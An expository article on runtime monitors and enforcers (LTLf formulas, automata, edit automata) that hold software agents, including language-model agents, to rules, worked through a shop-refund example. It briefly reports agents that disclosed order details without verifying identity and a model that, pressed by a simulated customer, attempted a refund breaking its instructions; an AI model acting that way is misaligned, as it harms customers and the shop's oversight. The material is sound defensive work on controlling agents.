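# Temporal-logic rules, automata and process models as runtime limits on autonomous software agents

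## What does it mean to enforce a rule while an agent is running?

Runtime enforcement keeps a program within a rule while the program runs. A separate mechanism compares each of the program's steps with the rule and intervenes when the next step would break it. The theory began in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which security policies a mechanism can enforce purely by monitoring execution, and introduced automata that specify exactly those policies. Hardware designers and researchers in business process management have since developed related methods. The technique is now also applied to programs that choose their own next steps and may have access to a payment system.

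An agent is software that chooses its own next action in pursuit of a task. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent senses its environment, reasons about which action suits its goals, acts, and starts again. They distinguish this autonomy from automation, in which software follows a predefined workflow exactly. An agent in their sense is still limited by a frame, within which it makes its own decisions.

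The component that chooses an agent's actions is often learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Today it is usually a large language model. On its own, a language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The model receives a list of available tools and generates a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments. The surrounding software parses and executes the request, then adds the result to the model's next input. Each observable step, a call or its result, is an event. The sequence of events in one run is a trace, and the part that exists so far is a prefix.

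### Between testing and proof

Runtime checking falls between testing and model checking, two older ways of gaining confidence in software. Testers run a program on chosen inputs and examine the output. Model checkers examine every execution that a model of the program allows, before anyone deploys it. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart compare model checking with runtime monitoring using L(φ), the set of all traces that satisfy a rule φ. A model checker has to show that every trace the system can produce lies in L(φ), whereas a runtime monitor has to decide only whether one observed trace w does, which is a far easier problem for most logics.

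Runtime monitoring also needs far less information than model checking, which requires a precise description of the system. The number of states a model checker must explore also grows explosively with the system's size. For these reasons, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) treats runtime monitoring as a compromise in which engineers prove what they can before deployment and leave other parts of the specification to a check on the live system. This compromise is close to necessary when the agent contains a language model, since nobody has a description of such a model from which a checker could enumerate what it will do. A monitor needs no such description because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, it deals only with observed executions and so works on black-box systems.

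The drawback is that runtime checking, like testing, is incomplete. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software harnesses that surround language-model agents, accepts the same limitation for its checking gates, whose results apply only to the run being observed. Ten thousand compliant runs therefore don't prove that the next one will comply. But unlike a test suite, the monitor is still in place to check the next run as it happens.

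### Two rules for a refund

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have four actions. *Identify* establishes who the customer is, *approve* records that a refund is allowed, *refund* sends the money, and *confirm* sends the customer a confirmation. This example is similar to, but simpler than, *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop tools in τ-bench include functions for finding a customer by email or by name and zip code, and a function for exchanging goods that comes with an instruction to explain the details and ask for an explicit yes or no.

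Kamath and colleagues describe a case from that benchmark that shows why the sequence of actions matters. A customer asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent in this trial ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent's output. It immediately looked up the order and disclosed the details without establishing who was asking. Looking up an order is normal for this agent, so a filter that inspected only that call would have no basis for blocking it, even though the agent had skipped the identity check that should have come first.

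Two rules about order will serve from here on:

- The approval rule: no refund before approval. In symbols, (¬refund) W approve.
- The confirmation rule: a confirmation eventually follows every refund. In symbols, G(refund → F confirm).

The symbols belong to linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. Linear temporal logic originally described concurrent programs that run forever, so its formulas refer to infinite traces, but customer-service cases end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* that each case of a business process should eventually reach one of its foreseen endings, so a monitor observes the beginning of a finite trace whose remainder is unknown.

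De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact semantics. A trace is a row of instants numbered from 0 to some last instant, and a formula is true of the trace if it is true at instant 0. In the refund example exactly one action happens at each instant. The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The temporal operators work as follows, when read at instant i:

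- X φ ("next") is true if there is an instant i+1 and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at i or at some later instant of the trace.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at i and at every later instant up to the last.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some instant j, at i or later, and φ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ U ψ is true or G φ is true.

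| Formula | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|
| X approve | ⟨identify, approve⟩ | ⟨approve⟩, which has no next instant |
| F confirm | ⟨refund, confirm⟩ | ⟨refund⟩ |
| G ¬refund | ⟨identify, approve⟩ | ⟨identify, refund⟩ |
| (¬refund) U approve | ⟨identify, approve, refund⟩ | ⟨identify⟩ |
| (¬refund) W approve | ⟨identify⟩ | ⟨identify, refund, approve⟩ |

The approval rule uses W because of traces like ⟨identify⟩, in which a customer identifies herself, asks when her parcel will arrive and leaves. No approval happens or needs to happen, but the run would violate (¬refund) U approve because U requires its right-hand side to become true eventually. Bauer and colleagues use U in their example, where nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function, and this suits a program that must initialise eventually.

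In the confirmation rule, G applies the condition at every instant, and F requires a confirmation at or after each refund. Without the condition, the formula would be G F confirm, which De Giacomo and Vardi show is equivalent on finite traces to requiring that the last event be a confirmation. The conditional rule keeps its intended meaning on finite traces, but a single confirmation at the end satisfies it for any number of refunds. Similarly, one approval permits every later refund in the same trace under the approval rule, so a shop that wants a fresh approval each time needs a different formula.

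To check such a rule, a computer needs an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace event by event and accepts or rejects it. A process model can also set limits. It explicitly describes the steps of a task and the paths between them, for example in a chart with arrows from "identify" to "approve" to "refund" to "confirm".

### Safety properties and obligations

The two refund rules fail in different ways. If the agent has produced ⟨identify, refund⟩, it has permanently broken the approval rule, because any later approval would still come after the refund. If the trace so far is ⟨identify, approve, refund⟩, the confirmation rule does not yet hold, but one confirmation event would satisfy it.

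The approval rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite point in the trace. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines a rule P as a safety property if every trace σ that violates P has a finite prefix σ′ such that every trace beginning with σ′ also violates P. For the approval rule, σ′ is the prefix that ends with the first unapproved refund.

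The confirmation rule fails this test. Any finite prefix, however many unconfirmed refunds it contains, can be extended with a confirmation to satisfy the rule, so a violation is settled only when the run ends. A rule like this is an obligation, a requirement that something must still happen, which an unfinished trace can leave open. Theorists of infinite traces call a rule a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a nearly identical rule, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", as his example of a rule for tool-using agents that is not a safety property.

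Many rules combine a prohibition with an obligation. The formula (¬refund) U approve is equivalent to the approval rule together with F approve. A refund before approval permanently violates the first part, and the second part requires an approval that may still come. Ligatti and colleagues cite a theorem that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. Deciding what a monitor should report while an obligation is still open is a separate problem.

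Some requirements fall outside this scheme. Ligatti and colleagues reserve the word "property" for rules that can be judged one trace at a time. Their example of a policy that is not a property requires cryptographic keys to be uniformly distributed across executions. Similarly, a shop may want its agent to refuse refunds at equal rates to customers in different regions. No single conversation satisfies or violates that requirement, so a mechanism that monitors one run at a time cannot enforce it.

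### Monitoring and enforcement

A monitor analyses the events in a trace and reports whether a rule holds, without changing what the system does. Cassar describes this role as passive. If the agent sends an unapproved refund, a monitor can alert a supervisor within milliseconds, but the money has already been sent. An enforcer can also intervene, because it sits between the agent and the outside world. It receives the agent's refund call before the payment system does, and may block, change or delay the call, or add an event of its own. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) similarly defines an enforcement monitor as a mechanism that transforms an untrusted sequence of events into one that complies with the property. Usage is loose, and security papers often write "monitor" for a mechanism that intervenes.

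Cassar also describes an intermediate arrangement, runtime adaptation, in which the mechanism lets a violation happen and then limits the damage. For the shop, that could mean freezing the agent's access to payments after one unapproved refund, which may be good practice but does not uphold the approval rule.

An enforcer is easy to build badly. One that blocks every action will never let an unapproved refund through, and it will never let anything else through either. Ligatti and colleagues therefore judge an enforcer by two demands:

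- Soundness: whatever the agent attempts, the trace that comes out of the enforcer obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the trace that the agent attempts already obeys the rule, the enforcer leaves it as it is, or at least turns it into an equivalent one.

More formally, for every input trace σ the enforcer must produce an output trace τ such that P(τ) is true (soundness) and, if P(σ) is already true, τ is equivalent to σ (transparency). The designer decides what counts as equivalent; the strictest choice is to require identical traces. An enforcer that blocks every action is sound, since an empty trace contains no refund and so breaks neither rule, but it is not transparent. Allowing every action is transparent but unsound. A useful enforcer for the approval rule leaves ⟨identify, approve, refund, confirm⟩ unchanged. When the agent attempts ⟨identify, refund, approve, refund, confirm⟩, the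 enforcer can drop the early refund and allow the rest.

Transparency protects only compliant runs. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) criticizes its own version of the requirement for placing no limit on what the enforcer does to a system that violates the rule. In the shop, an enforcer could respond to one early refund by blocking every later action in the conversation, including the properly approved refund, and still meet both demands. The paper adds a stronger requirement, eventual transparency, to restrain enforcers after a violation.

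Ray makes transparency stricter in another way for agents that act through tools. Because a payment or an email cannot be recalled once it has gone out, he requires the trace of actions the enforcer has let through to equal the trace the agent has proposed at every step, as long as the proposals comply. An enforcer that held back a compliant refund and released it three events later could satisfy Ligatti and colleagues' definition, which compares whole traces, but not Ray's.

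### Why unpredictability matters

Language-model agents do not reliably act the same way each time they attempt a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of them the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench*. The runs differed even though the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied much more in the sequence, which bears directly on rules about order. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found similar instability on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent,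 between 18 and 46 percent of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs under identical conditions.

Writing the rule into the agent's instructions does not solve the problem, because the instructions are just another input to the model whose behaviour is in doubt. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, the instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card pressed for a refund to a PayPal account, the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the transfer. Later models may well refuse, but a shop that relies on this is relying on a prediction of how a model will respond to pressure that nobody has tested yet.

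The definition of soundness covers every input trace, including unlikely ones that a confused or manipulated model might produce, so it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behavior. To show that an enforcer upholds the approval rule, an engineer needs to analyze only the enforcer, which is small and has known states, and not the model's weights. The argument still holds if the shop replaces the model, provided that every refund passes through the enforcer and that an *approve* event in the trace corresponds to a real approval. The agent's reaction to a blocked call remains just as hard to predict. It may seek approval, retry the same refund repeatedly, or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

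## What can a monitor conclude from an unfinished run?

Until the refund agent's run ends, a monitor has only a prefix of it, so its verdict must account for every way the run could continue. Engineers usually translate the rules into an automaton before the agent starts so that the monitor can compute these verdicts quickly.

### An automaton for the two refund rules

The translation computes what the rest of the trace must satisfy after each possible event. A stands for the approval rule, (¬refund) W approve, and C for the confirmation rule, G(refund → F confirm). At the start, the rest of the trace must satisfy A ∧ C, where ∧ means "and". An approval satisfies A permanently, so only C remains. A refund after that changes the requirement to F confirm ∧ C, and a confirmation changes it back to C. A refund at the start violates A, so the requirement becomes *false*, which no continuation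 can satisfy. These four requirements are the only ones that can arise in a run of any length, and they are the states of the automaton.

| State | Still required | approve | refund | confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet approved | A ∧ C | go to "approved" | go to "dead" | stay |
| Approved, nothing pending | C | stay | go to "awaiting" | stay |
| Refund awaiting confirmation | F confirm ∧ C | stay | stay | go to "approved" |
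| Dead | *false* | stay | stay | stay |

An *identify* event never changes the state. A state is accepting if its requirement holds when no further event comes. A and C hold on an empty remainder because it contains no refund, but F confirm fails because it requires a *confirm* event. So the two upper states are accepting and the two lower ones are not.

The run ⟨approve, refund, confirm⟩ passes through "approved" and "awaiting" and ends in "approved", so the automaton accepts it. The run ⟨refund⟩ goes straight to "dead". The run ⟨approve, refund⟩ ends in "awaiting", so the automaton rejects it, but one confirmation would return it to an accepting state.

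De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any LTLf formula. Each state of the resulting automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning one prefix can lead to several states at once. Making it deterministic, so that each prefix leads to exactly one state, can increase the number of states exponentially again.

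### Three verdicts or four

A plain yes or no treats ⟨refund⟩ and ⟨approve, refund⟩ alike, although only the second can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three truth values. A rule is true of a prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

Leucker explains in *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* that this definition rests on two maxims. Impartiality forbids a final verdict while some continuation of the run could still lead to a different one. Anticipation requires the final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. A monitor that follows both maxims reports an unapproved refund as soon as it occurs and never has to retract a report.

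Three values are too coarse for the shop, because "inconclusive" covers both a run with nothing pending and a run with an unconfirmed refund. The four-valued semantics splits the inconclusive cases by asking whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, state how to read the four verdicts off a deterministic automaton:

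- An accepting state is *permanently satisfied* if every state reachable from it is accepting, and *currently satisfied* otherwise.
- A non-accepting state is *permanently violated* if no accepting state is reachable from it, and *currently violated* otherwise.

| State | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet approved | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| Approved, nothing pending | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
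| Refund awaiting confirmation | inconclusive | currently violated |
| Dead | false | permanently violated |

No state of this automaton is permanently satisfied, because the agent could always make another refund and leave it unconfirmed. The approval rule on its own becomes permanently satisfied at the first approval, so a monitor can then stop checking it.

The middle verdicts are poor forecasts, although some papers, such as *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014), make them sound like forecasts by calling them "presumably true" and "presumably false". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) gives the example of a light that keeps alternating between off and on, under a rule that it must be on again and again. The verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. *A Counting Semantics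 for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) makes a similar criticism for rules with the form of the confirmation rule, and proposes verdicts that take earlier observations into account. Under the four-valued semantics, an agent that has confirmed ninety-nine refunds and just made its hundredth gets the same verdict as an agent that has made one refund and confirmed nothing.

This criticism is strongest when runs are infinite, because treating a prefix as complete is then arbitrary. But a customer-service conversation can stop at any moment, so "currently violated" means exactly that the shop has broken its rule if the customer leaves now. A supervisor still can't tell from the verdict how likely the confirmation is.

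### Rules that no prefix can decide

For some rules a monitor can never reach a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *good* for a rule if every infinite continuation satisfies the rule, *bad* if none does, and *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Their standard example of a non-monitorable rule is G F p, which on infinite traces means that p happens infinitely often. Any finite prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies this rule or in a way that violates it.

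The confirmation rule has the same defect if runs are infinite. After any prefix, the run can still satisfy the rule if the agent eventually confirms every refund, or violate it if the agent never confirms some later refund. The three-valued monitor for this rule therefore has a single state, and its verdict is always "inconclusive".

To find out how common such rules are, Bauer and colleagues used specifications from an existing survey of specification patterns for concurrent and reactive systems. Of the 447 specifications, 108 were labelled as linear temporal logic and 97 were usable formulas. For 43 of the 97, or 44 percent, the monitor consisted of a single inconclusive state. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with newer software, which gave a different result from the original tool for one formula. The formulas came from system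 design, where engineers can check infinite behaviour against a model, so the figure is not an estimate for rules written for monitoring.

Monitorability is also a coarse classification, since an unmonitorable property can still have a useful monitor. The conjunction A ∧ C is unmonitorable on infinite traces because no final verdict is possible after the first approval, yet its monitor catches every unapproved refund. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) makes a related point about earlier work, which classified whole properties only as monitorable or unmonitorable.

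Mascle and colleagues tried to make the 43 formulas monitorable with a "robust" semantics that grades violations. For a rule "always s", it distinguishes traces in which s holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. All 97 formulas are monitorable in this sense, but this requires only that every prefix can still lead to some information about the grade. For "s happens infinitely often", for example, the monitor reports only whether s has happened at least once.

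Another solution is to read the rules over finite traces. Every LTLf formula is then monitorable, as Winkler and colleagues point out, because the end of the run settles every rule. When the conversation closes, the confirmation rule is satisfied if the automaton is in an accepting state and violated if it is not. Until then, the verdict can only alternate between "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", as it would with infinite runs. The finite reading therefore helps only if the monitor can detect that the run has ended. A shop, for example, has to decide how long a customer must be silent before the case counts as closed. For an agent whose single run lasts months, the finite reading helps little and a deadline is more useful. If the confirmation must come within three events of the refund, the violation becomes permanent when the third event passes without a confirmation.

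### Rules that are compatible only for a while

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must not send a confirmation after closing the customer's account (G(close → G ¬confirm)). The agent then produces ⟨approve, refund, close⟩. The confirmation rule now requires a confirmation, but the closure rule forbids it.

| After the event | Approval rule | Confirmation rule | Closure rule | All three together |
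|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| refund | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| close | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

Three separate monitors report nothing new at *close*, because the agent could still satisfy the confirmation rule by sending a confirmation, or the closure rule by sending none. They would report a permanent violation only when the agent sends the forbidden confirmation or the run ends without one.

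The product of the automata detects the conflict at once. A product runs several automata side by side. Each of its states combines one state from each automaton, and it accepts only when all of them accept. The approval automaton no longer affects the result after the approval, so only the other two matter. The confirmation automaton is either *clear* or *pending*. The closure automaton is *open*, *closed* or, after a confirmation to a closed account, *broken*. After ⟨approve, refund, close⟩ the product is in the state (pending, closed). From there a confirmation leads to (clear, broken), and a refund after that leads to (pending, broken). No other state is reachable. Acceptance requires *clear* together with *open* or *closed*, so none of these three states is accepting and the labelling rule yields "permanently violated".

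De Giacomo and colleagues describe the same pattern in a ticket-booking process. A customer who pays must eventually collect a ticket, and no customer may both collect a ticket and cancel. When a customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels, no single rule's monitor changes its verdict, but the monitor for all the rules together moves to a permanent violation. Their system runs one automaton per rule to show which rules are involved and one for the conjunction to detect the violation early.

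The joint automaton also lets the monitor warn one event ahead, by listing the events that would lead to a permanent violation from the current state. While a refund awaits confirmation, the list contains *close*. After the agent closes an account with nothing pending, it contains *refund*, even though none of the shop's rules mentions refunds after closure. An enforcer could use the list to block these events before they happen.

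Combining the rules into one monitor can make it large, because their numbers of states multiply. Ten rules with three states each can need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, although many of these may be unreachable or equivalent.

### Building the automaton or rewriting the formula

A monitor can avoid building the automaton by keeping only the current requirement and rewriting it after each event, a method called progression. This is the same calculation that produced the four states above, but done only for events that happen. If φ⁺ is the result of rewriting φ with the current event, then F φ becomes φ⁺ ∨ F φ, where ∨ means "or", and G φ becomes φ⁺ ∧ G φ.

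A monitor that only rewrites the formula can detect violations late. After ⟨approve, refund, close⟩, the requirement contains F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm. A person can see that this is impossible, but a program that waits for the formula to become *false* will wait until a confirmation arrives or the run ends.

Bauer and colleagues analyse a similar delay in monitors that report only *informative* prefixes, meaning prefixes that contain the full explanation of a violation. How soon such a monitor reports a violation depends on how the rule is written. The formulas G p, G(p ∨ X *false*) and G(p ∨ F *false*) mean the same thing on infinite traces, since neither X *false* nor F *false* can ever hold. But when p fails, the monitor reports the violation immediately for G p, one event late for G(p ∨ X *false*), and never for G(p ∨ F *false*).

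Winkler and colleagues remove the delay by adding a satisfiability check, which tests whether any trace could satisfy a formula. At each event, their monitor rewrites the rule twice, first as if the event were the last and then as if more will follow. The first version shows whether the rule is currently satisfied or violated. If it is violated, a solver checks whether any continuation could satisfy the second version; if it is satisfied, the solver checks whether any continuation could violate the second version. In the refund example, the solver finds that no trace satisfies F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm, so the monitor reports a permanent violation at *close*.

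The engineer must build the whole deterministic automaton before the first event, and its number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. After that, the monitor does little more than look up the next state for each event. Progression needs no preparation, but each rewriting step can double the size of the formula, so after t events it may have grown by a factor of 2ᵗ, and the monitor has to check the satisfiability of the result. Simplification limits this growth. For example, a second unconfirmed refund yields F confirm ∧ F confirm, which a simplifier reduces to F confirm. With enough simplification, the same formulas eventually recur, and the monitor can reuse its earlier results.

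Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on rules a program had extracted from real business-process event logs. For each log, they joined the rules into one long formula and monitored it against traces from that log, which gave 3,637 pairs of formula and trace. Each method had 180 seconds per pair.

| Method | Pairs completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton built in advance | 2,621 | 72% |
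| Progression with satisfiability checks | 3,535 | 97% |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 98% |

The combined method starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready. Where both single methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Almost all of the automaton's failures occurred during construction, before it had read any events. Whenever progression timed out on a pair that the automaton completed, the final verdict was permanent, probably because proving that no suitable continuation exists is harder for the solver than finding one. Progression may therefore be slowest when a supervisor most needs an answer.

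Long formulas extracted by a program are a hard test, and a team with a few handwritten rules is unlikely to reach these limits. For the 54 monitorable formulas in the pattern collection, Bauer and colleagues found that the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and Mascle and colleagues report that none of those monitors had more than six states. Building the automaton makes sense for rule sets of that size. Progression suits long conjunctions and rules that change often, and it can report a verdict for each rule in the conjunction, which a single large automaton cannot easily do.

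Rules that compare numbers, such as a limit on the total refunded, are harder for both methods. No algorithm can determine the verdict in every case. A path to an accepting state in the automaton also no longer guarantees that the rule can still be satisfied. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a number x must increase at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the automaton still has a path to an accepting state, but no value of x can follow it because x has already passed 2. On 36 examples with arithmetic, progression completed 32 and an automaton-based method with extra bookkeeping for the numbers completed 19.

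### Rules about rules

Some requirements apply only when another rule has a particular status. If the agent has made an unapproved refund, the approval rule is permanently violated, but the shop may still want a follow-up, such as a report to a supervisor. De Giacomo and colleagues call a rule that refers to the verdict on another rule a *metaconstraint*. They first set out the idea in a 2014 technical report, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*.

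LTLf cannot express metaconstraints in general, because it cannot always describe the prefixes on which a given rule has a given verdict. Metaconstraints are therefore written in linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), which combines LTLf with regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and that φ holds where the stretch ends. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every stretch that starts now and matches ρ. LDLf can describe anything that a finite automaton can recognise, including "all prefixes that permanently violate the approval rule", and its standard decision problems are no harder in the worst case than those for LTLf.

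The simplest metaconstraint for the shop is a compensation, which requires the agent to file a report if the approval rule is permanently violated. Written as a plain implication, it is satisfied even by the run ⟨report, refund⟩, where the report comes before the breach. De Giacomo and colleagues prevent this with a *reactive* compensation: if the approval rule is permanently violated, then ⟨ρ⟩F report must hold, where ρ matches the prefixes that permanently violate the approval rule. The report must therefore come after the breach. In the run ⟨identify, refund, report⟩, this metaconstraint is currently satisfied, then currently violated, then permanently satisfied. The approval rule is permanently violated from the refund onward, since compensation does not undo the breach. An engineer could write this combination in LTLf by hand, but a program can carry out the general construction for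 any pair of rules, and the result is an ordinary formula with an ordinary automaton.

Another pattern applies a prohibition only while some other rule has a particular verdict. The shop could forbid *close* whenever the confirmation rule is currently violated. The run ⟨approve, refund, close⟩ would then break an explicit rule at its last event, and the monitor's report would show that the agent closed the account too early, not just that three rules can no longer all be satisfied.

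If a conflict arises anyway, so that two rules can no longer both be met, a priority metaconstraint requires the preferred one to hold. A shop that cares most about never writing to closed accounts would prefer the closure rule. After ⟨approve, refund, close⟩, its priority metaconstraint is currently satisfied, and it stays so as long as the agent does not confirm the refund.

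## Which rules can an enforcer uphold, and by what interventions?

A monitor can judge any LTLf rule by the end of the run. Upholding a rule is harder, and which rules an enforcer can uphold depends on what it can do to the agent's events. The simplest enforcer can only stop the run.

### Watching and halting

Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems belong to this class. He showed that they can enforce safety properties and nothing beyond them. The argument has three steps:

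1. The mechanism observes a single execution, so its decision can depend only on that execution. The policy must therefore be a property, a rule that applies to each trace separately.
2. The mechanism has no information about what the program will do next. Suppose a prefix violates the rule but some continuation would satisfy it. The program might stop at exactly that point, so the mechanism has to prevent the prefix, and this rules out the compliant continuation too. An enforceable rule must therefore have no such prefixes: once a prefix violates it, every continuation does.
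3. The mechanism can reject an execution only after finitely many steps. Every violating trace, even an infinite one, must therefore have a finite prefix that already violates the rule.

The last two steps together mean that every violating trace has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

The approval rule passes this test, but the confirmation rule fails at the second step. The prefix ⟨approve, refund⟩ violates the confirmation rule, and ⟨approve, refund, confirm⟩ satisfies it. If the mechanism allows the refund, it cannot make the agent confirm. If it halts the agent before the refund, it also prevents runs that would have complied. It could enforce a stricter safety property that implies the confirmation rule, such as "no refunds at all", but that would also block compliant runs.

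Schneider specifies enforceable policies with *security automata*, which reject a trace when they have no transition for the next event. For the approval rule, the state "not yet approved" has no transition for *refund*. Several automata can run side by side to enforce all their rules together. One of Schneider's examples has the same gap as the confirmation rule. Once a customer has paid, the automaton blocks every action by the seller except providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

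The method rests on three assumptions. The automaton must fit into finite memory, which Schneider considers no real limitation. The program must be unable to corrupt or bypass the mechanism. The mechanism must also be able to prevent the next event, which is impossible if that event is the passing of time. For example, "Nobody waits more than sixty seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but the mechanism cannot enforce it because time continues to pass after the program is halted. These mechanisms can therefore enforce only safety properties, but not every safety property.

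Terminating a customer-service agent over one premature refund is drastic. Schneider also considered telling the program that a step was refused so that it can try another. Allowing this as well as halting does not change which policies are enforceable. An enforcer of the approval rule can therefore return an error such as "no approval on record" in place of the refund's result, and the conversation can continue.

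### Dropping and adding events

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the enforcer as a machine that transforms the stream of events. They distinguish four kinds:

- A *truncation automaton* passes each event on or halts the run.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single event and let the run continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can halt the run or add events of its own ahead of the agent's current event, but it cannot drop an event and continue.
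- An *edit automaton* can do all of these things.

| Automaton | Refund attempted before approval | Approved refund that the agent may leave unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | halts the run | fails: it must allow or prevent the refund before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow |
| Suppression | drops the refund and continues | fails: it cannot restore a dropped refund when the confirmation arrives |
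| Insertion | halts the run, or inserts *approve* first | fails: if no further event arrives, it has no opportunity to add a confirmation |
| Edit | drops the refund, or holds it until an approval arrives | holds the refund until the agent confirms, then releases both |

Inserting *approve* satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose, because nobody has approved anything. Blocking is enough for this rule. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) similarly prove in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* that suppression alone can enforce every formula in the safety fragment of the logic they study.

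Insertion is useful where an extra event does no harm and its position is flexible. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice is redundant but harmless. An insertion automaton can therefore add a ticket check before the passenger boards. The confirmation rule doesn't allow adding the event early, because a confirmation counts only if it comes after the refund.

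The edit automaton solves the problem by delaying the refund. When the agent attempts an approved refund, the enforcer stores the call instead of sending it to the payment system. If the agent then confirms, the enforcer releases the refund followed by the confirmation, and the output equals the input. If the agent never confirms, the output is ⟨approve⟩, which satisfies both rules. Databases use the same technique when they record a transaction's intended changes and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

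Ligatti and colleagues conclude that edit automata can enforce any rule on finite runs, including obligations, provided that the empty run satisfies the rule and a program can decide whether a given run does. The automaton holds events back until the whole prefix complies, then releases them. It outputs a compliant run unchanged and cuts a violating run to its longest compliant prefix.

### Infinite renewal

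For runs that may never end, Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2005 that edit automata can enforce a large class of rules called *infinite renewal* properties. A property P belongs to this class if the following holds for every infinite trace σ:

P(σ) is true if and only if infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P.

The definition matches how the automaton works. Each time a prefix complies, the automaton releases all the events it has stored. If this happens infinitely often, it eventually releases every event, as transparency requires. If it happens only finitely often, the trace violates the rule, and the output stops at the last compliant prefix, as soundness requires. The conditions on the empty trace and on decidability still apply. Edit automata can also enforce a few rules outside the class, when only one compliant continuation remains and the automaton can compute and produce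 it unaided.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the confirmation rule. An infinite run that satisfies this rule has infinitely many points at which no refund is waiting for a confirmation. In a run that violates it, some refund is never followed by a confirmation, so no prefix that includes that refund complies.

The rule loses this status if each confirmation must name its refund. For example, a run might begin ⟨refund 1, refund 2, confirm 1, refund 3, confirm 2, refund 4, confirm 3⟩ and continue in the same pattern. The agent confirms every refund, but at least one is always open. The buffering automaton would never reach a compliant prefix, so it would release nothing. Ligatti and colleagues describe this pattern for programs that open and close resources, and note that two resources are enough to produce it. A shop can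 avoid much of the problem by treating each customer's case as a separate trace, so that an open refund delays only that case.

### Why agents make buffering difficult

An edit automaton reports an action as accepted while still holding it back, so the program must be able to continue without the real result. Agents often can't, because a language model usually receives the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. For example, if the enforcer holds a refund until the agent confirms, and the agent waits for the refund's result before confirming, the run is stuck.

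Ligatti, one of the inventors of edit automata, later objected with Reddy that the model excludes even a program that reads an input and prints it, because it does not represent the results of actions. Their paper, *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010), proposes *mandatory results automata*, which respond to each event before the program continues. These are stronger than truncation automata because they can replace actions and filter results, but weaker than edit automata because they cannot postpone a decision until they have seen later actions.

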